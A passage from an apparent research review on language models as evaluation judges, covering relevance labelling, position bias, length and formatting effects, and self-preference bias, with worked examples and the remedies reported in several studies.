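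Depending on the examples and the year, the assessors had highlighted 53 to 62% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini extracted, and the model extracted 67 to 84% of the text they had highlighted. The Llama model was often unselective. With one set of examples, it extracted more than half of the article in 81% of cases in the 2009 data and 70% in the 2010 data. Returning a whole article captures all the relevant text but doesn't identify which parts are relevant. Both models did worse when the relevant text was in several separate places.

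This is a reason for caution about labels on long documents, but it is indirect evidence of how the models arrive at them. The researchers collected the labels and the extracts with separate prompts, so an extract may not show what led to the label. There is also only one set of human highlights, and two people might well mark different sentences in the same article, so some of the gap may be ordinary variation between people.

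### Stating the need more fully

Some disagreements arise because the model has too little information about what the searcher wanted. Someone who searches "do goldfish grow" while choosing a tank has no use for a passage about how long goldfish live, but someone with a general interest in goldfish might, and the query alone doesn't show which is searching. Traditional TREC topics avoid this problem by including a description of the need and a narrative that explains what counts as relevant. The Deep Learning queries came from Bing's logs and have neither.

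Keller and colleagues had language models write the missing parts, then had four models label the passages with and without them.

| Given to the models | Passages called relevant, 2019 | Passages called relevant, 2020 | Kappa among the models, 2019 | Kappa among the models, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 71% | 63% | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Query and description | 66% | 58% | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Query, description and narrative | 60% | 51% | 0.43 | 0.49 |
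| (Assessors' labels) | 44% | 32% | – | – |

The full version removed about two-fifths of the gap between the share of passages the models called relevant and the share the assessors did. So where the models seem to call too many passages relevant, a good part of the excess is a reasonable response to a vague request.

Descriptions and narratives written by a model are guesses at what the searcher wanted, and they helped more when they drew on human labels. For the largest OpenAI model in the study, kappa with the 2019 assessors was 0.41 with the query alone. Adding a description and narrative that a model had written from the query lowered kappa to 0.37, although the average error in the grades also fell. Kappa rose to 0.46 when the model writing them had also seen one passage that people had found relevant and one that they had not. On the 2004 topics, where the original descriptions and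 narratives exist, the human versions gave a kappa of 0.56 and the best model-written ones 0.44. Someone who knows what the searcher wants should therefore write it down for both the model and the assessors.

### A ceiling on what a test can measure

Soboroff's objection to model labels would hold even if the models were as accurate as people. A ranking that exactly follows the answer key gets a perfect score, whoever wrote the labels, and a system that corrects one of the labeller's mistakes loses points for departing from the key. If a model writes the key, the evaluation therefore can't show that any system is better than that model.

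Three documents are enough to show the effect. Suppose the searcher would find A and B relevant, but the model labels A and C relevant. One search system uses the same model to rank documents, a better system ranks them as the searcher would, and an older system makes mistakes of its own. The scores are nDCG@3:

| System | Ranking | Score with the searcher's labels | Score with the model's labels |
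|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the labelling model | A, C, B | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Better system | A, B, C | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Older system | B, C, A | 0.92 | 0.69 |

The model's labels rank the better system below the one that repeats the model's mistake. Adding queries would not change this, because the system that copies the model gets a perfect score on every query. But the labels still rank the better system above the older one, so a test can detect some improvements even when its labels are wrong.

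A model's labels can correctly rank systems that are more accurate than the model, if the systems' errors are independent of the model's. Suppose the labels are right for 80% of documents, and two systems classify documents as relevant or not with 90% and 95% accuracy. With independent errors, the better system agrees with the labels on 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of documents and the other on 74%. The ranking is correct, but the gap shrinks from five points to three, so the test needs more data to detect it. A system that shares all the model's errors, however, would agree with the labels on 100% of documents while being right on only 80%. Soboroff's conclusion that model labels can measure only systems weaker than the model is therefore too strong. Shared errors are the main problem, and he has good reason to expect them, since search systems increasingly contain the same language models.

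Soboroff grants that human labels also impose a ceiling on measured performance. Assessors make mistakes, some of which TREC participants find, and a second assessor's choices, scored as a run against the first's, would not get a perfect score. He accepts this ceiling because search engines are trying to reach human performance. A more practical defence is that search systems have little opportunity to copy one assessor's mistakes.

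He also allows an exception for a labeller that knows more than the systems it measures, such as a model trained on human labels for the same queries. Faggioli and colleagues add that a judge can be larger and slower than any model that has to answer searches in real time. A larger judge helps only if it makes fewer mistakes than the smaller model and also makes different ones.

Another reply is that models may apply instructions more consistently. Faggioli and colleagues argue that models don't get bored or tired, and that documents judged earlier need not influence their later judgments. Human assessors do stray from their instructions. TREC's guidelines for the podcast evaluation reserved the highest grade for certain types of topic, but Mansour and colleagues found that assessors had used it on every type.

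But a model can be consistently too strict or too lenient, and its strictness depends partly on the prompt. Mohtadi and colleagues gave model judges different roles, such as a subject expert or an evidence checker. Most labels stayed close to those from the ordinary prompt, but the roles made the judges stricter or more lenient. The ranking of systems was stable with large models and less stable with small ones. A judge's consistency doesn't show which of these roles gives the right labels.

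### Whether relevance needs people

Faggioli and colleagues' main argument against model judges is that models are not people. Measures of search quality rest on whether a person finds the results useful, and only the person who uses them can tell. They consider the objection that this difference may not matter if nobody can distinguish a model's label from a human one, and answer that nobody had yet ruled out systematic differences between models and real users.

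The argument shows convincingly that searchers should decide what counts as relevant, since a page about damp walls has to help the person who has one. It is a weaker reason for having people write every label, because an assessor is also guessing what someone else needs. In Microsoft's test, GPT-4 predicted what searchers wanted better than the company's employees did, but Microsoft could find this out only because searchers had marked their own results. If a collection had only model labels, those labels could differ from what searchers want without affecting the scores, and developers who tuned their systems on them would build the difference into their products.

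## Does the order or layout of the material change the verdict?

Swapping two texts and asking the judge again shows whether its verdict depends on their order. Many model judges change their choice after the swap, mostly when the texts are about equally good. Some of the strongest models of early 2026 show almost no preference for either position on ordinary chatbot answers, but others of the same generation favor one. Scoring one text at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because the order in which the prompt lists the grades can also affect the score.

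### One hundred pairs in both orders

A judge has position bias if moving a text within the prompt changes the verdict. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, write J(A, B) for the verdict when the judge reads A first and B second. It is 1 if the judge prefers the first text, −1 if it prefers the second, and 0 for a tie. A judge that ignores order satisfies

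J(A, B) = −J(B, A)

for every pair, which means that it names the same winner both times or calls a tie both times.

Suppose systems X and Y are equally good, and a judge compares their answers to 100 questions in both orders. In 60 pairs the same answer wins both times, 30 for X and 30 for Y. In another 30 pairs the judge picks whichever answer comes first, and in the remaining 10 it picks whichever comes second. X would then win 30 + 30 = 60 comparisons if it always came first, but 30 + 10 = 40 if it always came second. Order alone can therefore give either system a 20-point lead.

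This judge's inconsistency rate, the share of pairs with conflicting verdicts, is 40%. Its lean toward the first answer is 10 points, because that answer won 60% of the verdicts (120 of 200) and would win 50% with a neutral judge. If 20 of the conflicting pairs had gone to the first answer and 20 to the second, the inconsistency rate would still be 40% but the lean would be zero. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) also measure consistency and fairness between positions separately in *A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of 15 judges.

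### Measured rates

Feng and colleagues tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Llama3-8B was inconsistent on 76.2% of them, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25.3%. These figures count a win in one order and a tie in the other as inconsistent. Some of the conflicts may be random variation that would also appear if the judge saw the same prompt twice, but that alone can't explain Llama3-8B's figure. A judge that picked "first", "second" or "tie" at random would be inconsistent on two-thirds of the pairs, and no judge that ignores order can be expected to exceed that rate.

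Larger sets of judges show similar rates. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers containing advertisements, eight judges broke the rule in 31% of cases on average, and the best judge broke it in 24%.

A smaller study, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), is harder to interpret. Two OpenAI models compared a pair of good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per pair. GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first answer on 21 questions, more than chance would usually produce. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is consistent with chance. However, Yagubyan reports shuffling the order between trials, and uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for a particular answer in each pair, regardless of its position. If the counts refer to that particular answer, they partly measure the judge's preference for it.

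Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026, on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts. They measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from 50%, in either direction.

| Judge | Distance from 50%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
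| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

Newer or more expensive models are not always fairer. GPT-5.4 had a larger value than GPT-4o's 4.5. Repeating a prompt doesn't reveal the problem, since Qwen 3 8B had the largest value in the table but gave the most consistent verdicts of the judges tested with repeated prompts.

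The values measure lean only approximately. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict in 7.7% of pairs, which could shift the first answer's share of wins by at most 3.9 points, but its value was 5.7. Ties probably explain the difference, because every tie lowers that share. The researchers also turned off written reasoning for several models, including GPT-5.4, so these models might behave differently in normal use.

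Reasoning doesn't seem to eliminate the effect. Lech Mazur (2026) announced a benchmark in which judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story. The median model changed its choice in 45% of the pairs he calls decisive. GPT-5.4 with its reasoning set to high changed its choice most often, at 66%.

The direction of the bias can also change with the material. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had GPT-5.4-mini compare school texts by how easy they are to understand, and student essays by quality. When swapping the order changed its verdict, it favoured the first text in 97% of cases for school texts and 3% for essays. On news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary in 273 of the 329 pairs where order affected the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second in 794 of 908 such pairs and the first in one. A developer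 therefore can't measure a model's bias once and subtract it from every later result.

### Why close pairs change most

Brocai and Becker describe pairwise judging with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference in quality. Adding a term for position shows why order matters most when that difference is small:

P(first text wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Δ + b))

Δ is the quality of the first text minus that of the second, as the judge sees it, and b is the judge's bias towards the first position. For example, when b is 0.5, two equally good texts each win 62% of the time when they come first and 38% when they come second. With the same bias, a text that is better by 2 wins 92% of the time when it comes first and 82% when it comes second, so it is likely to win in either position.

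Feng and colleagues tested this with 650 questions and six answers to each. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, one model wrote all six. All 13 judges were less consistent on the hard version, including these four:

| Judge | Inconsistent, answers from six models | Inconsistent, answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
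| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 57% |
| (People) | 15% | 33% |

The figures for people come from 20 graduate students and a sample of 50 questions. They can't show how much order affects a person, because one student judged a pair in one order and a different student judged it in the other. Feng and colleagues did this so that nobody would remember an earlier verdict, but ordinary disagreement between two people then also counts as inconsistency. Showing the same people both orders several weeks apart could isolate the order effect. The students found the hard version harder, taking 10.4 minutes per pair instead of 7.3.

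Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistent verdicts on pairs of similar quality do little harm if the aim is to rank texts. They tested six judges on 200 school texts and 200 essays that people had already rated. On the school texts, the small model Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 22% of pairs, and on 9% of the quarter closest in quality. Its ranking still had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with the human ranking, about the same as the 0.69 of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on the quarter of pairs farthest apart in quality correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy, compared with 0.25 for the closest quarter.

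This result is a good reason not to reject a judge for its overall inconsistency rate, but it doesn't justify showing the judge each pair in only one order. The judges in this experiment saw every pair in both orders, so much of their bias cancelled before the rankings were computed. The texts also varied widely in quality, whereas a developer comparing two good systems, or choosing between several answers from one model, mostly has pairs that are close in quality.

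### The order of grades and criteria

A pointwise judge grades one text at a time, usually by choosing from a list of grades, as in a multiple-choice question. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a grade's position in the list matters. They gave six open models a scale of five grades, each with a description, and presented it in ten orders so that each grade appeared in each position twice. A judge that considered only what the grades mean would pick each position 20% of the time, even if it gave some grades more often than others.

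| Judge, on *SummEval* | Picked the first grade listed | Picked the last grade listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20% | 21% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12% | 31% |

When one prompt covered several criteria, such as coherence and fluency, changing their order also changed the scores.

On two sets of chatbot questions with four answers per question, changing only the order in which the prompt listed the grades changed which answer ranked first on 15 to 41% of the questions. The UMBRELA prompt also lists its grades in a fixed order, so its relevance labels may depend on that order too, although Xu and colleagues did not test relevance judging.

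### What the remedies leave uncorrected

The simplest remedy is to choose the order at random for each pair. It costs nothing and stops one system from always having the better position. The remedies give these results for X and Y, the two equally good systems:

| Method | Prompts | Wins for X | Wins for Y | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X always first | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Random order | 100 | About 50 | About 50 | 0 |
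| Both orders, conflicts as ties | 200 | 30 | 30 | 40 |

With random order, a coin toss still decides each of the 40 pairs on which the judge's verdict depends on the order. X's total therefore varies with a standard deviation of about three wins, so a result of 53 to 47 would not show that X is better. With more questions, this noise becomes smaller relative to the total.

Judging each pair in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as ties prevents the order from deciding the winner. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses this method to compare configurations of a question-answering system. The method can leave few clear winners. In *WARP* (2026), it produced ties in 46% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4 and in up to 86% for Amazon Nova Pro.

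The method can also discard correct verdicts. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) tested it on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is made to look attractive. Accuracy fell by 4 to 13 percentage points for every judge. The size of the loss depends on how ties are scored. When the verdict changes with the order, a judge that sees only one random order is right half the time on average. Giving half a point for each tie would therefore cancel the loss, while counting ties as errors makes the method score worse than using one random order.

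Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids many of these ties but doesn't help when the bias is overwhelming. If a judge gives whichever text comes first a 99% chance of being better, each text averages 50% regardless of its quality.

For rubrics, the equivalent is to average scores over several orders of the grades. Xu and colleagues found that random orders worked about as well as a perfectly balanced set. For the models that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%. In 8 of 12 cases, averaging over ten balanced orders brought scores measurably closer to human ratings than using the usual order ten times. Part of this gain may come from finer distinctions between texts rather than reduced bias. With random sampling turned off, running the same prompt ten times gives nearly the same whole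 number each time, while ten different prompts can give an average such as 3.4.

Li, Wang and colleagues changed the layout of the answers instead. Their method in *Split and Merge* (2023) works like this:

1. A program cuts both answers into the same number of segments of similar length, always at the end of a sentence.
2. It interleaves them, so that the judge reads the first part of A, the first part of B, the second part of A, and so on.
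3. The judge gives a verdict in both orders. If the verdicts agree, the program accepts them.
4. If they conflict, the program looks for cuts that give matching segments as many words in common as possible, and the judge tries again.
5. If the verdicts still conflict, there is no result.

On 640 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, this raised consistency from 28% to 83% for Claude 2 and from 93% to 97% for GPT-4 when the judge only had to name the better answer. Qwen, which rated pairs on a scale from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, improved only from 8% to 9%. The second attempt would raise consistency somewhat even if the splitting had no effect, because it gives the judge another chance to give consistent verdicts. Interleaving also makes it harder to judge whether an answer reads well as a whole. This may matter little for MT-Bench answers, which average 194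 tokens, but much more for reports like those in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which average over 9,000.

### Length and formatting

Swapping can't correct a preference that the judge has in both orders, such as one for longer answers. Statistical correction estimates what would have happened if the answers had been equally long. One way is to fit a logistic regression to the verdicts:

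ln [P / (1 − P)] = q + c × d

P is the chance that system A wins, d is how much longer its answer is, c is the effect of length, and q is A's advantage at equal length. Suppose A wins 70% of comparisons when its answer is 100 words longer and 39% when it is 100 words shorter. The left-hand side is 0.85 in the first case and −0.45 in the second. At equal length it is halfway between, at 0.20, which corresponds to a 55% win rate. If A wrote the longer answer to 90 of 100 questions, its uncorrected win rate would be about 67%, so most of its apparent lead came from length.

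The regression doesn't show whether the judge was wrong to prefer the longer answers. If A's extra 100 words added a necessary warning or a missing step, they improved the answer, and the correction wrongly discounts that improvement. A developer can check this by having people compare the content of some of the longer and shorter answers.

Length bias may have become less of a problem. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length for all 21 judges. They warn that they used only one prompt design. The values are also surprisingly small, since random variation in 2,391 pairs would typically move a correlation by about 0.02. The calculation also doesn't account for quality, so a judge that favors long answers could still score near zero if the longer answers in the set were slightly worse.

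Formatting had a clearer effect in the LLMBar researchers' study. Four of its five judges preferred answers formatted with Markdown (a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type) more often than people did. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose the formatted version 53% of the time, within three points of the human rate. Having the judge reason first reduced the bias by about a fifth for Gemini Pro and by more than a quarter for Claude. The researchers recommend giving all answers the same formatting before judging, or telling the judge to ignore it. But if the user will see the formatting, a judge that ignores it won't give credit for a table that makes an answer easier to use.

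## Do models favour their own writing?

Some language models choose their own text more often than its quality warrants. This bias is known as self-preference, and early studies overstated it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier experiments with a stricter control, and only about a tenth of the measured effect remained. Some of the larger models, though, still substantially preferred their own wrong answers.

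### What a high self-rating can mean

Suppose a model compares its own answers with another model's and picks its own 70% of the time. Its answers may be better, so this alone doesn't show bias. If independent human raters pick them 60% of the time, only the remaining 10 points might be due to bias. If the raters pick them 75% of the time, the model is underrating its own answers.

The 10 points could still come from errors that the judge shares with the writer, rather than from favouritism. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will write "Sydney" and later mark that answer as correct, whoever wrote it. Alternatively, the judge may favour text that resembles its own, whether or not the text is any better.

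Here is one way in which the judge could reach 70 out of 100:

| | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer the judge's answer | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Raters prefer the other answer | 16 | 24 | 40 |

The judge wrongly chose its own answer on 16 questions and wrongly rejected it on 6, an excess of 10. To test whether authorship matters, a researcher can take the 40 questions on which the judge's answers lost and replace those answers with a third model's losing answers. If the judge picks the third model's answers 14 times, poor judging explains 14 of the 16 undeserved wins, and self-preference can explain only the other two.

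### Recognising its own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, which also contained human summaries. The researchers then paired each model's summaries with those from the other sources and asked the model, in separate prompts, which summary was better and which one it had written. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

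GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could tell its summaries only from the human ones. All three models preferred their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was human. That preference may have been partly justified, since one of the datasets was the CNN and Daily Mail collection, whose reference summaries the experts in *SummEval* also rated poorly. (With better human summaries, model judges have preferred the human ones on content.)

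The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using pairs from 500 articles. Recognition rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with it. Training on one dataset also had this effect on the other.

The researchers ran several checks on the cause. Judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training, so training had not simply made the models write better ones. The researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and the results fell on the same line. They then labelled each summary with its source and swapped the labels. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label, even when the label was false. Swapping the labels made no clear difference for them on the other dataset, or for Llama 2 on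 either.

The label test shows that telling a judge who wrote a text can change its verdict. It is weaker evidence that a judge recognises its own text without a label and favours it for that reason. The training result also has a simpler possible explanation. The models learned to answer with the number of their own summary, and they may have carried that habit over to the question about quality, which had a similar format. The unrelated tasks can't rule this out, because none of them rewarded picking the model's own text. Panickssery and colleagues describe their evidence as initial and say it doesn't prove the causal claim.

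They also had no human ratings of the summaries. As indirect evidence of unjustified preference, they point out that when two models judged the same pairs, the shares each gave its own summaries added up to more than 100%. But judges of unequal skill can produce this result without favouritism. Suppose model A's summary is better in 80% of the pairs. If A judges perfectly and B guesses, A picks its own summary 80% of the time and B picks its own 50% of the time, for a total of 130%. Llama 2 reversed its preference in 89% of pairs when the order changed, so it was not far from guessing.

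### Familiar wording

Another explanation is that judges favour text they find probable, whoever wrote it. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a model. For a text of n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token one tenth. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model, because it builds its text from tokens to which it assigns high probability.

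*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested whether models favour their own writing, using 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which people voted for one of two models' responses. Most of the open models tested favoured the response with lower perplexity, meaning the one more predictable to the judge, and four of them did so more strongly than the human voters. At a given difference in perplexity, most judges were about as likely to choose another model's text as their own. This suggests that a judge would give the same advantage to any writer whose style is similar to its own.

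The researchers couldn't run this test on GPT-4, because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities, although GPT-4 had shown the most self-preference of their eight judges. Their measure of it was

bias = P(judge picks its own | people prefer its own) − P(judge picks the other | people prefer the other)

When people preferred GPT-4's response to another model's, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 pairs (94%), but when they preferred the other response, it agreed in only 118 of 278 (42%). Despite this 52-point difference, GPT-4 chose its own responses only about two points more often than people did, in 90% of all pairs compared with 88%. When one model is usually better, a judge with a good general sense of quality will make most of its mistakes on the exceptions. Part of the difference may therefore reflect GPT-4's lead over its rivals in 2023.

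Later evidence gives less support to the perplexity explanation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied 12 newer judges and found that self-preference was more closely related to recognition and output length than to perplexity. Recognition and perplexity are also hard to separate, since a model might recognise its text because the wording is familiar.

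### Subtracting the quality of the answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, control for quality by having other models judge the same pairs. Their measure, the DBG score, uses the same kind of formula that describes position bias. Δ is the true quality of the judge's answer minus that of the other answer, and b is the extra credit that the judge gives itself:

DBG = average of [1 / (1 + e^−(Δ + b)) − 1 / (1 + e^−Δ)]

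In practice, the score is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate that outside judges give them. If the judge gives its own answers a 70% win rate and the outside judges give them 60%, the score is 10 points. The score also depends on how evenly matched the models are. A b of about 0.44 raises a 60% win rate to 70%, but raises a 90% win rate to only 93%.

The outside judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They decided by majority, and human annotators agreed with that majority on 74 of 100 pairs. Comparing a model's verdicts with the outside judges' can change the conclusion. The outside judges gave Qwen2.5-72B's answers a win rate of 54.5% against Llama-3.1-70B's. Qwen gave its own answers 52.3%, which is higher than the 50.0% Llama gave them but lower than the outside judges' figure, so by that measure Qwen did not favour itself.

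When Qwen2.5 models of different sizes judged their own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models favour themselves less. But the DBG score corrects for the quality of the answers and not for poor judging, which can also produce a high score. A very small model's answers rarely beat those of a model with 70 billion parameters. If they deserved to win 8% of the time, a judge that tossed a coin would pick them 50% of the time and score 42 points without favouring either model.

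### A regression on human ratings

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings and allowed for differences between judges. Their regression predicts the rating that judge j gives to an answer:

rating = aⱼ + βⱼ × human score + γⱼ × own + λ × family + c

Here aⱼ measures the judge's leniency and βⱼ how closely it follows the human scores. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the same family did. Each is 0 otherwise. The constant c depends on the criterion, such as helpfulness. If βⱼ is 0.8, the self-preference γⱼ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero, an answer with a human score of 0.5 gets 0.40 when an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 when the judge did.

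Nine models each answered 596 prompts. Three trained annotators and all nine models rated the resulting 5,364 answers on up to six criteria. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own, especially on faithfulness. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but they were comparable to the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The bias could therefore decide which of those two ranked higher.

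If the judge's answers are better in a way the human annotators' scores fail to capture, the regression counts the difference as self-preference. Agreement among the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged only 0.28, partly because most answers received similar high scores. The main results held when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from models in uninvolved families, and when they controlled for length.

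Another gap in the method is that it compares the judge's own answers with other answers that received the same human score, but not necessarily on the same prompts. A model tends to answer badly when it doesn't understand the question, and it is also a poor judge of answers to such questions. It may overrate its own bad answers for that reason alone.

### Another model's wrong answer as a control

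Roytburg and colleagues closed this gap with the replacement test from the example of 100 questions. They first find the questions on which the judge's answer is wrong or worse than a reference answer. For each one, they look for other models whose answers also lost to that reference. The judge then compares the reference with its own answer and, separately, with each of these stand-ins:

excess = P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks a stand-in's losing answer)

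The average excess measures self-preference. For the Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions that Chen and colleagues had also used, the control reverses the apparent effect of size:

| Parameters | Picks its own losing answer | Picks a stand-in's losing answer | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
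| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest model's judgements were close to chance, regardless of who had written the answer. The largest made far fewer mistakes, but it accepted its own losing answers twice as often as other models' losing answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports a similar pattern on tasks with checkable answers. Much of capable models' self-preference was legitimate because their answers were better, but when they answered wrongly, they favoured their wrong answers more strongly than weaker models did.

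Across 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the preference that judges showed for their own losing answers also appeared with the stand-ins. After controlling for this, about half of the individual results remained statistically significant. The control removed nearly all of the effect on mathematics problems and about two-thirds of it on questions that test truthfulness.

No self-preference remained in the news summaries of Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 picked its own summary over a better reference 47 to 49% of the time, but picked a stand-in's summary over the same reference 67 to 70% of the time. A gap that large in the opposite direction suggests that the stand-ins may have been better than GPT-4's summaries, since two texts can lose to the same reference, one narrowly and the other badly. This part of the study also used only 59 of GPT-4's losing summaries from one dataset and 104 from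 the other, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were worse. The summaries therefore no longer support self-preference, but the result doesn't establish that GPT-4 was biased against its own writing.

The stand-ins seem to have been reasonably well matched, since judges with high win rates mostly had stand-ins with high win rates (a correlation of 0.85). The results were also similar when the researchers used only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. This matters for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where some of the strongest effects survived. Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answers 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than it picked the stand-ins' wrong answers. A judge's belief in a particular wrong option would not explain a difference that remains when the stand-ins chose the same option.

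### Favouritism on yes-or-no criteria

A judge might have less room for favouritism if it only checks whether an answer meets a specific requirement, such as containing no commas. Pombal and colleagues tested this with requirements that a program can also check. They counted how often a judge wrongly passed a requirement that the answer had failed, and calculated

ratio = error rate on the judge's own answers / average error rate on unrelated models' answers

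On simple writing instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two of these results were statistically significant. On programming problems, where each criterion was a test that the code had to pass, most judges had a ratio clearly above 1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's was 1.8 and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 was still rarely wrong, giving the correct verdict on 97% of all the tests. An error rate of 10% on its own code and 0.5% on other models' code, for example, would give a ratio of 20.

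The researchers grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them, in case GPT-5's failures were harder to spot. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. But this control cannot detect an error specific to GPT-5. If GPT-5 misreads a problem, writes code for the wrong task and misreads the problem again as a judge, the other judges may all find the fault easily. The ratio would reflect GPT-5 making the same error as writer and judge, which a stand-in with the same misreading could reveal.

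Programs can't check most criteria for medical conversations, so Pombal and colleagues instead used the majority verdict of five models from different families. After correction for its general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points higher than this panel did on a 100-point scale. The two Claude judges also scored GPT-5 higher than the panel did, by 1.0 and 1.9 points, so the panel's score may be somewhat too low. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy. It was also stronger on criteria that describe a fault.

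### Preference for relatives

A judge may also favour other models from its own family, which often share training data, style and mistakes. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found this in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of two older Claude models that showed almost no self-preference themselves. Leaving out a model's ratings of its own answers is therefore not always enough. (Judges can also favour models trained on text that the judge generated, even when the two come from different families.)

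The medical conversations provide weaker evidence. Pombal and colleagues report that Gemma judges overrated other Gemma models, particularly the smallest. The two larger Gemma judges rated the smallest Gemma model 3.1 and 4.4 points too high, but four of the Llama and Qwen judges also overrated it, by 3.2 to 4.9 points. Only the smallest Gemma judge clearly favoured other Gemma models, by 6 to 8 points. GPT-5 rated the study's open OpenAI model 1.5 points too low. A shared developer is therefore an imperfect guide to which models a judge will favour.

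### Remedies

Removing the writers' names from the prompt is easy, and the experiment with swapped labels shows why it is worth doing. But the style of a text can still reveal its origin. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) describes using a third model to replace two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. This made judges, especially the more capable ones, worse at recognising their own answers. But replacing words can only correct a preference that depends on recognition. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same kind of reading questions, only one of three judges still favoured its own wrong answers.

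Chen and colleagues disguised style more thoroughly by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style. When that style was "attractive", the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This drop might overstate the benefit, because rewriting may also bring the answers closer in quality. The outside judges' win rates would then move towards 50%, which would lower the score even for a judge that chose at random.

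Having judges reason before giving a verdict has had mixed results. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that it reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues, using the stand-in control, found that reasoning helped some judges but made several Qwen models worse.

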